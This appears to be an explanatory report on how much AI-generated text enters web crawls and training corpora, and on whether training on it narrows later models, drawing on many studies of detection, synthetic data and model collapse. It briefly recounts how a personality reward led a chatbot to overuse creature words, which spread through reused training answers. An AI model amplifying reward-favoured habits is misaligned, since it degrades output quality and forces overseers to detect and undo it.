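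The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. On the official template, developers report which kinds of data they used but not how much, and nobody audits their answers, as Maynard points out in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group that grades the summaries, found that most developers name Common Crawl without saying which of its crawls they used (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). The omission matters because crawls from before 2022 contain very little AI text.

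### A quarter of web pages

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026. They counted only pages with at least 500 characters of main text. They estimate that about 24% of these pages in the latest snapshot contained text that AI had generated or edited, up from roughly 2% at the end of 2021. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

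The researchers also sorted sites into six groups by how central they are, meaning how many other well-linked sites link to them. The most central group includes WordPress.org and the Internet Archive. The two least central groups include a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville.

| Pages in August 2026 | Share with AI-generated or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| Most central sites | 11.6% |
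| Least central sites | 27.5% |
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com | 29.5% |
| .org | 14.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |

The two outermost groups contain 70.5% of the pages and account for 78.8% of the increase since 2021. Central and peripheral sites also differ in language, page length and type of domain, but these differences explain little of the gap. The adjusted estimates are still 11.1% for the most central sites and 26.7% for the least central.

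Some other counts are higher because they cover only new English text. Visokay and colleagues cite an estimate by Dolezal and colleagues that put the share at about 35% of newly archived English pages by mid-2025. The company Graphite found that nearly half of newly published English articles were mainly AI-generated, and this share had levelled off after early 2025. The overall share of pages can still rise after that, because each crawl mixes new pages with old ones and the new ones gradually make up more of the total.

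### Correcting the detectors' mistakes

Detectors miss some AI text and flag some human text, so the share of pages they flag isn't the same as the share that contain AI text. Visokay and colleagues mainly used an open version of the detector Pangram. In tests on collections it hadn't been trained on, it caught 72.5% of fully AI-generated English texts. It also flagged 4.5% of English-only web pages from before 2022.

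Suppose that 200 of 1,000 English pages contain AI text. The detector catches 145 of them and wrongly flags 36 of the 800 human pages, so it flags 181 pages in all. To work backwards, let $f$ be the flagged share, $s$ the share of AI pages that the detector catches, and $e$ the share of human pages that it wrongly flags. The true share is then

$$p=\frac{f-e}{s-e}=\frac{0.181-0.045}{0.725-0.045}=0.20.$$

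In this example, the uncorrected 18.1% is slightly too low. For years before ChatGPT, the uncorrected figure is much too high, because the detector would flag 45 of 1,000 pages even if people had written them all. The researchers' full model applies this kind of correction separately to different languages, page lengths and types of site.

The researchers estimated false alarms from the 30 crawls made before 2022, treating nearly every flag as a mistake. This seems safe because Pangram's stronger commercial detector flagged only two of 20,100 pages from those crawls, and neither was among the 1,593 that the open version had flagged.

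The share of AI text that the detector catches is harder to establish, because nobody knows which recent web pages are AI-generated. On the English test collections, the detector caught between 66% and 100% of AI text. In the example above, the same 181 flags would mean that 22% of pages contained AI text if the detector caught 66% of it, and 14% if it caught all of it. The published 95% interval for the overall figure, 22.9% to 24.4%, is much narrower, partly because it rests on the assumption that the detector performs about as well on web pages as on the test collections.

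The detector is less reliable outside English. It caught only 36.3% of AI texts in other languages, and more than half of the non-English pages were in languages that none of the test collections covered. The 17.0% estimate for non-English pages is therefore less certain than its interval (15.4% to 18.4%) suggests.

Visokay and colleagues ran a second detector, Binoculars, on pages containing English. By their estimates, it was hardly better than guessing on web pages, so the result depends almost entirely on Pangram. The two detectors also tend to miss the same AI-written examples, which makes the model underestimate the share of AI text. "About a quarter" is a reasonable estimate, but the decimals are not very reliable.

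### From pages to training text

A quarter of pages may be more or less than a quarter of the words a model learns from. A 100-word notice and a 5,000-word essay each count as one page, and so does a long human article that a model only edited. A pretraining corpus can also combine crawls from many years. For example, OpenAI's crawled data for GPT-6 Astra goes back to about 2013.

Developers then discard much of what they collect. *AICC* (2025) describes a typical sequence in which they delete exact copies, select pages by language, drop pages that fail simple quality rules or match a blocklist, and then delete near-copies.

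The AI share of a crawl depends on whether it is measured in pages or words, and on what filtering removes. In an invented example, a crawl has 24 AI pages of 400 words each and 76 human pages of 800 words each. AI text makes up 24% of the pages but only 14% of the words. If filtering removes half of the human words and three quarters of the AI words, the AI share of words falls to 7%. If it instead removes three quarters of the human words and half of the AI words, the share rises to 24%.

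Real filters could raise or lower the share of AI text in training data. Removing near-copies should eliminate a lot of mass-produced AI text. But many developers also use classifiers to select "high-quality" documents, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that filters trained on Wikipedia and similar text tend to favour writing from wealthy, educated and urban areas. Such a filter might well score a chatbot's tidy paragraphs above less polished human writing. The companies don't say in their summaries how much AI text is left after filtering.

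### Text made for pretraining

Some developers deliberately add far more model-written text to their training data than they probably collect by accident. For example, the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text that the data company DatologyAI generated for the models in the report. About 6.5 trillion of these were rephrased web text, 1 trillion were in languages other than English, and 0.8 trillion were computer code. Trinity Large was trained on 17 trillion tokens sampled from a mix of 20 trillion. If all the synthetic text went into that mix, it made up about 40% of the mix.

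Developers rephrase a page by asking a model for a new version with the same information. *Recycling the Web* (2025) rephrased pages that quality filters had rejected and mixed the improved versions with an equal amount of ordinary web text. Models trained on the mix performed better overall. Other projects have asked models for versions written like Wikipedia or set out as questions and answers.

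A rephrased page may take its facts from something a person wrote in 2015, but its wording comes from a recent model. Using only old crawls therefore doesn't keep model-written prose out of a corpus if the developer then has a model rephrase them. How much tuned style gets in this way must depend on the model and its instructions, since a model told to imitate Wikipedia may not sound like a chatbot. None of these reports gives counts of marker words in the rephrased text.

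Other developers give less detail. NVIDIA says it trained one of its Nemotron 3.5 models on more than 20 trillion tokens of "high-quality curated and synthetically-generated data", without separating the two. OpenAI says it uses synthetic data where specialised examples are scarce and for skills such as reasoning and coding, but its summary doesn't distinguish pretraining from later stages.

A corpus can even be entirely synthetic. *It's All Training* (2026) introduces SYNTH, a corpus that models generated from 50,000 Wikipedia articles. Training on it combines pretraining and post-training in a single stage, so the resulting model can answer questions without separate post-training. The same small model trained on web text gave no valid answers until after post-training. Synthetic pretraining therefore blurs the difference between base and tuned models, which makes comparing them a less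 reliable way to measure the effects of tuning.

### Answers reused as examples

Developers can train a new model directly on model-written answers during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), as they did with Tülu 3 and Olmo 3. Training one model on another's output is called distillation. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) says some of the company's own datasets come from "synthetic distilled data".

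Some developers try to stop rivals from copying their models. In a passage quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Anthropic says that when its software detects a request related to distillation, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead of Fable 5. This may protect Fable 5's abilities, but a rival would still collect answers in a Claude model's style.

Conversations with users are another possible source of model-written text. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all say they train on some users' chats, subject to privacy settings or consent. A chat contains the chatbot's replies as well as the user's messages, but the companies don't say in their summaries whether new models learn to imitate those replies.

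The best-documented case of reuse is the habit of mentioning goblins that OpenAI traced to its reward for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. OpenAI began checking the model's verbal tics after users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had noticed a few goblins and gremlins asked to include those words in the check. Use of "gremlin" had risen by 52%, and of "goblin" by much more, but neither increase seemed alarming at the time.

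When GPT-5.4 used creature words even more, OpenAI looked for a cause. It used Codex, its coding tool, to compare answers that a model had given to the same task during training, some with creature words and some without. The comparison pointed to the Nerdy reward.

According to OpenAI, this reward started a loop. The words became more common in the answers the model produced during training, some of those answers went into the SFT data, and imitating them made the model use the words even more readily. OpenAI also identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

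OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and creature words became less common in GPT-5.4's answers. It also removed the reward that favoured creature words and filtered training data containing them. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which was already in training, so OpenAI added an instruction in Codex to suppress mentions of goblins. Its account has no figures for a model trained after these changes.

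Mentions of goblins were unusually easy to catch because they stand out and rarely belong in an answer about software. A similar rise in "underscore" could have gone unnoticed for longer, and a filter for it would have removed many ordinary uses, as a filter for "frog" would have. Searching for particular words doesn't help with habits of tone.

Since the loop ran entirely within OpenAI's own training, it says nothing about how often habits return through the public web.

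### Models as judges

Models can also influence their successors by choosing between answers. Anthropic explained in a 2024 notice that in its method, Constitutional AI, written principles guide both the training of Claude and judgements about its outputs. Model judges are cheaper than human raters, but if they rate tuned style more highly, each new model trained on their choices could adopt more of that style.

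Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested whether post-training itself makes models prefer predictable writing when they act as judges. They used two families of open models with 7 billion parameters, OLMo 2 and Zephyr, and had the version from each stage of training write very short stories. They then showed each version 200 pairs of stories by the other family and measured how likely it was to call each story "better". They showed every pair in both orders to cancel out any preference for the first or second position.

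Their measure of predictability is a story's average surprise per token. A separate model reads the story and gives a probability to each token that comes next, and the surprise is the negative logarithm of that probability. They then fitted the formula

$$P(\text{choose } x) = a + b\,(S_x - S_y) + c\,(\log L_x - \log L_y),$$

where $S$ is a story's surprise score and $L$ its length. A negative $b$ means that the judge prefers the more predictable story when length is equal.

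Training clearly changed how the models wrote. Measured by a base model from the other family, stories from the trained versions of OLMo 2 were 7% to 9% less surprising than those from the base version. For Zephyr, the drop was 24% to 25%. Nearly all of this change came during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the stage where Olmo 3 also lost most of its variety.

As judges, they changed very little. The table shows $b$ at each stage.

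| Stage | OLMo 2 | Zephyr |
|---|---|---|
| Base | −0.057 | +0.024 |
| SFT | −0.048 | +0.023 |
| DPO | −0.064 | +0.076 |
| Reinforcement learning | −0.069 | none |

The two stories in an average pair for OLMo 2 differed by 0.40 in surprise. At that difference, the base version favored the more predictable story by about 2.3 percentage points (0.057 × 0.40), and the final version by about 2.8. The half-point increase after training is well within the margin of error, and Zephyr's estimates moved in the opposite direction. The data are also consistent with a larger shift, of up to 2.7 points on an average pair and about 5 on the pairs that differed most.

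A shift of a few points could still matter, because preference tuning can magnify a slight bias. A model judge can also pass on a bias towards predictable text that its base model already had. Nik Khah and Bahreini cite Wataoka and colleagues, who found that finished model judges score predictable text higher than people do.

Even OLMo 2's lean toward predictable stories may not be due to their predictability. The two stories in a pair always came from different stages of training, and later stages write more predictably, so the judge may have preferred the later model's stories for other reasons. When the researchers controlled for this, the estimates for OLMo 2's later stages changed sign.

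The two researchers tried to build a cleaner test from stories by a single model, but couldn't make the stories less predictable without making some of them incoherent. In one of the incoherent stories, a character says that a river vanished centuries ago and then asks why it is missing from the map. The researchers read eight pairs without knowing which story was which, and preferred the more predictable one in six. A judge that also prefers the more predictable stories might only be rewarding stories that make sense.

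Other changes in the judges were much larger. When asked which story was "more creative", both base models nearly always chose a story over a copy with its words in random order. The trained versions did not, and Zephyr's SFT version chose the scrambled copy 87% of the time. Every version passed this test when asked which story was "better". Training also made Zephyr favour longer stories more strongly, which could encourage long answers, but it pushed OLMo 2 towards shorter stories when asked which was "better".

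These are small models judging fiction from ten prompts. None of them judged stories from its own model family, though that would be the closest case to a company using its model to rate answers from that model's successor.

### Losing the record of human language

Model-written text also gets into the data that researchers use as a record of how people write. One example is wordfreq, a free database of word frequencies whose data end in 2021. It covered more than 40 languages and drew on sources including Wikipedia, subtitles, news, books and Reddit, according to 404 Media. Its creator, Robyn Speer, decided in September 2024 to stop updating it because of model-written text, jmason.ie (2024) reported.

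In *Why wordfreq will not be updated*, Speer writes, "I don't think anyone has reliable information about post-2021 language usage by humans," and gives "delve" as an example of a word whose frequency models have distorted. Speer's other reasons for ending the updates were that X and Reddit had closed off data that used to be free, and that Speer no longer wanted to work on anything that could help generative AI.

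By Visokay and colleagues' estimates, roughly a tenth of web pages contained AI text when Speer stopped. That would ruin the figures for some words but barely affect others. If models wrote a tenth of all the words in a collection, a word they use 50 times as often as people do would appear 5.9 times as often as in purely human text (0.9 + 0.1 × 50), while a word they use 10% more often would appear only 1% more often.

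Speer's statement is too broad for language as a whole, because recordings of unscripted speech still show which words people choose for themselves. The problem is harder to avoid in writing, even when researchers collect new text themselves, as Schaeffer and colleagues found with their crowd workers.

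## Does training on such text narrow later models?

In simulations and small experiments, models lose variety when each one learns from the output of the one before. Nobody has shown the same effect in models trained on the web, which still includes human writing. Researchers call the loss of rare content and variety *model collapse*, but they use the term loosely. In *Position*, a critical review, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) counted eight definitions in 28 papers. Several concern how well a model predicts human text, not how varied its own text is, so a model can avoid collapse under those definitions even though its output becomes less varied.

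### Copies of copies

To see the basic mechanism, suppose a bell curve describes how sentence length varies in human writing. Draw 100 lengths from it, then fit a new bell curve to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the curve that makes those 100 lengths most probable. Draw 100 lengths from the new curve, throw the old ones away, and repeat.

The new curve is on average slightly too narrow, because samples lie closer to their own average than to the true one. With $n$ samples per generation, the expected variance (the square of the standard deviation) after $t$ generations is

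$$E[\sigma_t^2] = \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^{t}\sigma_0^2.$$

For $n = 100$, on average about 90% of the variance is left after ten generations, 37% after 100 and less than 1% after 500. A typical run loses more variance than this. After 100 generations, half of all runs have less than about 13% of the original variance, and a few runs with much wider curves pull the average up.

Correcting the slight underestimate doesn't stop the variance from shrinking. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) analyses a version in which each fit is right on average, so the expected variance never changes. The variance in any single run still shrinks towards zero, because random errors build up and nothing pulls the curve back to its original width. With 100 samples, a typical run has lost more than 60% of its variance after 100 generations. Larger samples slow the loss,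 and the paper shows that increasing the sample size fast enough from one generation to the next can prevent collapse.

Rare content disappears first. A phrase that occurs in 1% of texts has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 100 texts ($0.99^{100}$). If the sample lacks the phrase and the next model learns only from that sample, the phrase is permanently lost.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues made this idea famous in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They proved that the variance of the refitted bell curve eventually reaches zero, then tested the idea on OPT-125M, a small base model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, had it continue each passage, trained the next generation on those continuations, and repeated the process. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model wrote about churches, while the ninth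 generation listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

That experiment exaggerates what happens in practice. Each model wrote its continuations with beam search, which searches for highly probable text instead of drawing words at random, so every generation discarded unusual wording. Performance fell only slightly when each round of training kept a random 10% of the original data.

Random sampling error also matters much less at the scale of real training. With a million samples per generation, the bell curve loses only 0.01% of its expected variance in 100 generations. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that in a similar setup, with as much data as the public web holds, people could train trillions of models before noticing total collapse. They expect some rare content to disappear but say it is unclear how much or how quickly.

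### Keeping the original data

Older web text remains available after a model is trained. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, therefore tested both replacing the old data with new text in each generation and adding the new text to all the old data.

Estimating an average shows why this matters. If each generation replaces the data, every new batch adds the same amount of random error, and after 100 generations the expected squared error is 100 times that of the first estimate. If the data accumulate, batch $i$ makes up only $1/i$ of the pool, so it adds only $1/i^2$ as much squared error. The total then never exceeds

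$$1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\dots=\frac{\pi^2}{6}\approx 1.64$$

times the error of the first estimate. Keeping the old data also protects the width of the bell curve. With 100 samples per generation, about 98% of the variance survives on average, however many generations follow.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same contrast in language models with 9 to 125 million parameters. They trained the models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and had each generation write as much text as the original collection contained. Later models became worse at predicting held-out stories when the new text replaced the old, but did at least as well as the first models when it was added to the old.

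This is good evidence against runaway decline, but weaker evidence about variety. The researchers measured prediction error. Even their "original" data, TinyStories, came from tuned models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In a separate experiment with pictures of faces, accumulation preserved major differences such as gender, but the models stopped generating details such as glasses.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) finds that model-written data keep doing harm in a mixture unless their share shrinks towards zero. Despite the apparent contradiction, this is compatible with the accumulation result, because a model can be permanently somewhat worse than one trained only on human data without getting worse in every generation. *Strong Model Collapse* counts the permanent gap as collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the term for the repeated decline.

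In later theoretical work, the outcome depends on more than the share of human text. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulating data can prevent collapse even as that share approaches zero, but it also constructs artificial cases in which collapse happens arbitrarily fast. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies networks of models that learn from one another. A model in such a network can train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing if all its sources are stable.

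### What happens when developers select the text?

The reassuring results for the bell curve assume that each generation copies its data with only random error. But developers filter their data, and preference tuning moves models towards answers that raters like.

Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) proved in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* that biased selection can drive variance to zero even when the original data stay in the pool. Suppose each generation refits a bell curve to the pool, then adds only the half of its samples nearest the average. If the samples are so large that random error disappears, the curve's variance would stay constant without selection, but with it the variance falls to 14% of its original value after ten generations and 2% after 100.

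Qiao and colleagues mainly consider organisations, such as hospitals, that may judge synthetic data against their own narrow records. They note that the same mathematics also covers choosing outputs by human preference. The result applies to a developer only if its selection favours the same target in every generation.

Their experiments, which used images, compared random selection with two standard methods that judged images against an unrepresentative reference set. After ten rounds on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, random selection scored 0.48 for variety, and the other two methods scored 0.35 and 0.47. On faces, random selection scored only 0.28, and the other two scored 0.46 and 0.51. A skewed filter therefore doesn't always leave less variety than no filter, at least over ten rounds.

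### Six generations of summaries, abstracts and stories

Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, measured the variety of text directly. They fine-tuned OPT-350M, a larger version of the model that Shumailov and colleagues used, on examples by people. The resulting model wrote a new training set of the same size, and the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of OPT-350M on it. They continued for six generations on three tasks:

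- summarising news articles, with about 307,000 training examples
- completing abstracts of papers on language technology, with about 41,000
- writing stories from prompts posted on Reddit, with about 273,000

Only the first generation learned from human examples. The table shows, as percentages, the share of three-word sequences that were distinct, the variety of sentence structures, and the variety of meaning. The researchers measured variety of structure by using software to turn each sentence into a tree of grammatical links and comparing how much the trees differed. They measured variety of meaning by the distances between embeddings.

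| Task | Measure | Human text | Generation 1 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Word sequences | 81.1 | 68.5 | 49.2 |
| | Sentence structure | 3.17 | 1.65 | 0.82 |
| | Meaning | 46.6 | 47.2 | 46.6 |
| Abstracts | Word sequences | 75.0 | 48.3 | 29.5 |
| | Sentence structure | 4.52 | 3.80 | 4.10 |
| | Meaning | 40.4 | 39.4 | 37.1 |
| Stories | Word sequences | 70.6 | 44.2 | 38.6 |
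| | Sentence structure | 4.84 | 4.23 | 1.96 |
| | Meaning | 43.7 | 41.4 | 42.5 |

Variety of wording fell in every generation on all three tasks, but much of the loss came in generation 1, before any model was trained on another's output. For stories, the score for word sequences fell by 26 points in generation 1 and by less than six points over the next five generations.

Whether creative tasks suffer most, as Guo and colleagues conclude, depends on the measure. Between generations 1 and 6, the score for variety of word sequences fell by 13% for stories, 28% for news summaries and 39% for abstracts. Variety of sentence structure fell by about half in stories and summaries but rose slightly in abstracts.

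The settings used to generate the text probably explain part of the decline. For news summaries, the models could choose each word only from the most likely options that together made up 10% of the probability, which usually leaves a single word. The limit was 50% for abstracts and 90% for stories. The researchers also lowered the temperature, which makes unlikely words even rarer. Each generation therefore learned from text that was already less varied than the previous model could have produced, much as in the selection example.

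The abstracts show how a common feature can come to dominate the text. Papers on language technology often end with a link to their code. By the fifth generation, one sample abstract consisted largely of invented links and repeated statements that code was available.

In Guo and colleagues' experiment, meaning stayed nearly as varied as before. Karouzos and colleagues found the opposite during the post-training of Olmo 3, where wording often became more varied and meaning less so. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the Olmo 3 study compared repeated answers to the same prompt, while Guo and colleagues compared texts on different subjects, which keeps the measured variety of meaning high. Guo and colleagues also noticed that sentences fitted together less well in later generations, so some of the remaining variety may be incoherence.

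In a further test with stories, the researchers added human examples that had not been used to train any earlier model. These made up about a fifth of the training data in each round but slowed the decline in variety only slightly. When the researchers instead removed the 20% of model-written stories that a program rated least grammatical, variety fell faster, probably because the program gave ordinary sentences higher ratings.

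The experiment was far from real pretraining. It used one small base model, narrow tasks and no preference tuning, and even the test that included new human examples discarded the old ones. Guo and colleagues considered a realistic web setting impossible, partly because they had no usable collection of model-written text that people had posted online.

### One word over several generations

None of these experiments reproduces the full loop, in which a developer pretrains a base model, tunes it, and later trains another base model on a corpus that includes the tuned model's text. A toy calculation for a hypothetical word illustrates what could happen.

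Suppose people use the word in a share $h$ = 0.1% of texts and never change this habit. A base model uses it as often as its training corpus does, $c_t$. Tuning then multiplies the word's odds by $k$, and the tuned model writes a share $s$ of the next corpus. If $m_{t+1}$ is the tuned model's rate, then

$$\frac{m_{t+1}}{1-m_{t+1}} = k\,\frac{c_t}{1-c_t}, \qquad c_{t+1} = (1-s)\,h + s\,m_{t+1}.$$

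This example uses $s$ = 0.24, the share of web pages that Visokay and colleagues estimate contained AI text in August 2026. With $k$ = 10, a model trained on purely human text uses the word in 0.99% of its texts after tuning. The word therefore appears in 0.76 × 0.1% + 0.24 × 0.99% = 0.31% of texts in the next corpus. The table shows how the corpus rate changes for a word that tuning strongly favours, one that it mildly favours and one that it avoids.

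| Corpus | $k$ = 10 | $k$ = 3 | $k$ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text only | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| After 1 generation | 0.31% | 0.15% | 0.08% |
| After 2 generations | 0.81% | 0.18% | 0.08% |
| After 3 generations | 1.9% | 0.21% | 0.08% |
| After 5 generations | 7.1% | 0.24% | 0.08% |
| In the long run | 15.7% | 0.27% | 0.08% |

With $k$ = 10, use of the word rises sharply until it appears in about 65% of tuned models' texts. With $k$ = 3, its use levels off at less than three times the rate in human writing.

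The difference comes from a threshold. For a rare word, the odds are almost the same as the rate, so the equations reduce to

$$c_{t+1}\approx(1-s)\,h+sk\,c_t.$$

If $sk$ is below 1, each generation passes on a smaller excess than it received, and the corpus rate settles near $(1-s)h/(1-sk)$. If $sk$ is above 1, the word keeps spreading until it is no longer rare. With $s$ = 0.24, $sk$ reaches 1 when $k$ is about 4.2.

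In this model, a word that tuning avoids can never fall below 76% of its original rate, because human text makes up 76% of the corpus. The danger to variety here comes from favoured words crowding out their alternatives, not from rare words disappearing.

The most important assumption is that developers tune every generation in the same way. "Underscore" was 29 times as common in the tuned version of one Llama model as in its base version, far above the threshold. But preferences change, as the fall of "delve" shows. GPT-5's edits multiply that word's odds by about 0.7. If $k$ dropped from 10 to 0.7 after two generations, the corpus rate would fall from 0.81% to 0.21% in a single step.

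A constant multiplier also describes preference tuning better than supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In the idealised formula for preference tuning, a fixed difference in reward multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. In SFT, a model moves towards the rate in its example answers, regardless of the rate in its pretraining corpus. If SFT set the tuned model's rate at 1% in every generation, the corpus rate would rise to 0.32% and stay there.

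The value of $s$ is uncertain as well, because AI text's share of a finished corpus may be quite different from its share of web pages. That text also comes from many models, which don't all favour the same words.

### When writers adapt too

People may also change how they write. If the human rate in the toy calculation rose by 44%, as use of "delve" did at its peak in science and technology podcasts, the long-run corpus rate for $k$ = 3 would be 0.38% instead of 0.27%. Two papers from 2026 study this kind of adaptation more generally.

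Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, represent each writer's style as a set of frequencies for words and constructions. Every writer has a preferred style that never changes. With repeated use of a model, the writer settles at a mixture, giving weight $\lambda$ to the model's style and $1-\lambda$ to their own. The researchers compare three arrangements:

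- If everyone uses the same unchanging model, the differences between any two writers shrink to $1-\lambda$ of their original size. With $\lambda$ = 0.5, half of each difference remains.
- If the shared model also keeps learning from what people write, the style they converge on moves. The differences between writers still end up at half their original size, provided that everyone gives the model the same weight.
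- If each writer has a personal model that also learns from their own text, the differences shrink to $(1-\lambda)/(1-\rho\lambda)$. Here $\rho$ is the weight on the writer's own text, as opposed to everyone's, when the model learns. With $\lambda$ = 0.5 and $\rho$ = 2/3, three quarters of each difference remains, and with $\rho$ = 1 all of it does.

Variety therefore disappears completely only if writers give up their own preferences or all prefer the same style. Otherwise it settles at a lower level and stays there as long as people rely on the model to the same degree. If they stopped using it, they would drift back to their preferred styles. This recovery follows from the assumption that preferences never change. That assumption may not hold for people who learned to write by reading chatbot text, so the loss could last for them.

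Thejaswi and colleagues also let writers choose how much to conform. Writers benefit from sounding standard, sounding like themselves and standing out from others. If these benefits have made-up weights of 3, 1 and 1, each writer does best by moving two thirds of the way to the model's style, but writers as a group would do best by moving only halfway. The two differ because a writer who conforms also makes everyone else stand out less. The formula assumes that how one writer differs from the model is unrelated to how others do.

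This framework has no tuning step, so nothing like the multiplier $k$ exaggerates particular words. A model that learns from people moves towards their average style. The framework may therefore understate how far the shared style could move.

Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, use equations linking human thinking ability, data quality and model capability to predict a tipping point in people's reliance on AI. All three can grow together while reliance stays below that point, but with more reliance, people's abilities and data quality decline and models settle into a state with little variety.

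The equations that Wu and colleagues simulate don't support a tipping point. For any fixed level of reliance above zero, they are linear and have one stable equilibrium. As reliance increases, that equilibrium gets steadily worse, but it never becomes unstable or gives way to another. The researchers place the threshold where data quality changes most sharply. None of the model's three variables measures variety, so the loss of variety is an interpretation added to the result. The researchers describe the model as conceptual and didn't fit it to data.

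### Have recent web crawls changed the models trained on them?

The closest thing to a direct test is in Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, a report on a public pretraining corpus built from 96 crawls by Common Crawl. The team trained two 1.8-billion-parameter models on each crawl, using 27 billion tokens per model, and compared their scores on standard tests.

Hugging Face tracked AI text by counting seven words and phrases that ChatGPT often uses, including "delve", "rich tapestry", "certainly!" and "it's important to note". Their combined frequency stayed roughly constant until the crawl of spring 2023, then rose steeply. Models trained on the most recent crawls still did well on the tests. Hugging Face concludes that AI text doesn't seem to do drastic harm, but leaves open whether this holds for much larger training runs.

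The conclusion is reasonable but narrow. Some older crawls produced much better models than others, and the team couldn't explain why, so a benefit from one change in the web could have hidden harm from another. The newest crawls dated from 2024, when the share of pages with AI text was probably less than half of what it was in August 2026. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), the accompanying paper, acknowledges that the team used only academic tests and didn't tune the models. Such tests could miss a loss of variety, because a model can answer the questions correctly and still write the same story every time.

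In 2026, Hugging Face still cited this result as showing that AI text on the web had caused no degradation. It also cited Kang and colleagues' study of more than 1,000 models, in which a corpus with about 30% rephrased text sped up training and showed no signs of degradation. Training speed and test scores don't measure whether a model's output has become less varied.

FineWeb offers a real example of the effects of selection. For a version called FineWeb-Edu, the team had Llama 3 rate the educational value of web pages, trained a classifier on the ratings and discarded 92% of the corpus. Models trained on the remaining pages did better on knowledge tests and were better at predicting Wikipedia and academic papers, but they were generally worse at predicting Reddit posts and tweets in African American English. The filter selected educational pages, not AI text, but its effect on less formal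 writing is the kind of loss that worries researchers who study selection.

Comparisons between older and newer models don't settle the question either. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) found that newer models used a narrower range of words and grammar than earlier base models, while human news writing stayed stable. Because only the newer models were tuned, the difference could come entirely from post-training. In *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026), models from 2026 used larger vocabularies than those from 2024, but their answers also differed in length, which affects the comparison.

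Chatbot text may have already influenced base models. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B frequently uses "delve into", and several recent base models share the same metaphors, but neither finding shows where the models learned these habits. OpenAI's "goblin" case concerns answers reused in post-training, not text from the web.

The missing experiment is to train two base models on the same recent crawl, removing as much AI text as possible for one and an equal amount of other text for the other. Researchers would then tune both models identically and have them answer the same open-ended prompts many times. Using one crawl would avoid confusing the effect of AI text with changes in what people write about. To test the whole loop, researchers would repeat this over several generations, adding text from each tuned model to the next corpus.

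A small version of this test looks feasible, since each of Hugging Face's crawl models took only about 310 hours to train on one graphics chip. Hugging Face says it released all the models from its dataset experiments. If the crawl models are among them, researchers could measure how varied their output is without training new ones. That would cover only untuned models and crawls up to 2024.

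## What reduces the effect?

Some remedies widen the range of answers a model gives, while others only make its usual answers harder to recognise as AI-written. Removing "delve" and em dashes from chatbot text, for example, does not stop a later model from learning the same few ideas from it.

### Removing the style from a tuned model

*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared how base models and their tuned versions continued the same human-written openings of essays, news articles, abstracts, stories and opinion pieces. The detector Pangram flagged 98.5% of the tuned models' continuations as AI-written, but only 9.2% of the base models'. Part of this gap came from the chat format used to prompt the tuned models. When three pairs of models received identical raw text, the rates for the tuned versions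 were still 31 to 90 percentage points higher.

They then looked for the style inside the models. At each layer of its network, a model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, $x$. The researchers averaged these lists while each version continued 25 openings, and subtracted the base model's average from the tuned model's. The difference, scaled to length 1, gives a direction $v$. Their method, PASTA, removes whatever part of $x$ lies along that direction as the tuned model writes:

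$$x' = x - (v\cdot x)\,v.$$

If $x$ were (3, 4) and $v$ were (1, 0), the result would be (0, 4). The researchers tried the directions from different layers and kept the one that lowered Pangram's detection rate most. The method requires no further training, but it requires access to the model's internals and to its base version.

On 500 new openings, the share of outputs that Pangram flagged as AI-written fell by 73 to 98 percentage points in seven of 11 models, but by only about six points in Tülu 3 and Olmo 3. Removing random directions instead, which the researchers tried in four models, lowered the share by less than two points.

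A model judge rated PASTA's continuations less fluent and less relevant than those of the ordinary tuned models, though still better than the base models'. The average drop in ratings probably understates the loss of quality when PASTA works, because two of the five models compared were Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, on which it had little effect. Removing more of the direction lowered detection further, but partly by damaging the writing.

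Anand and colleagues saw plainer phrasing and less formatting in the examples they read. PASTA has been shown to hide the tuned style, but they didn't measure whether it also restores variety among repeated answers to the same prompt.

### Training on varied human answers

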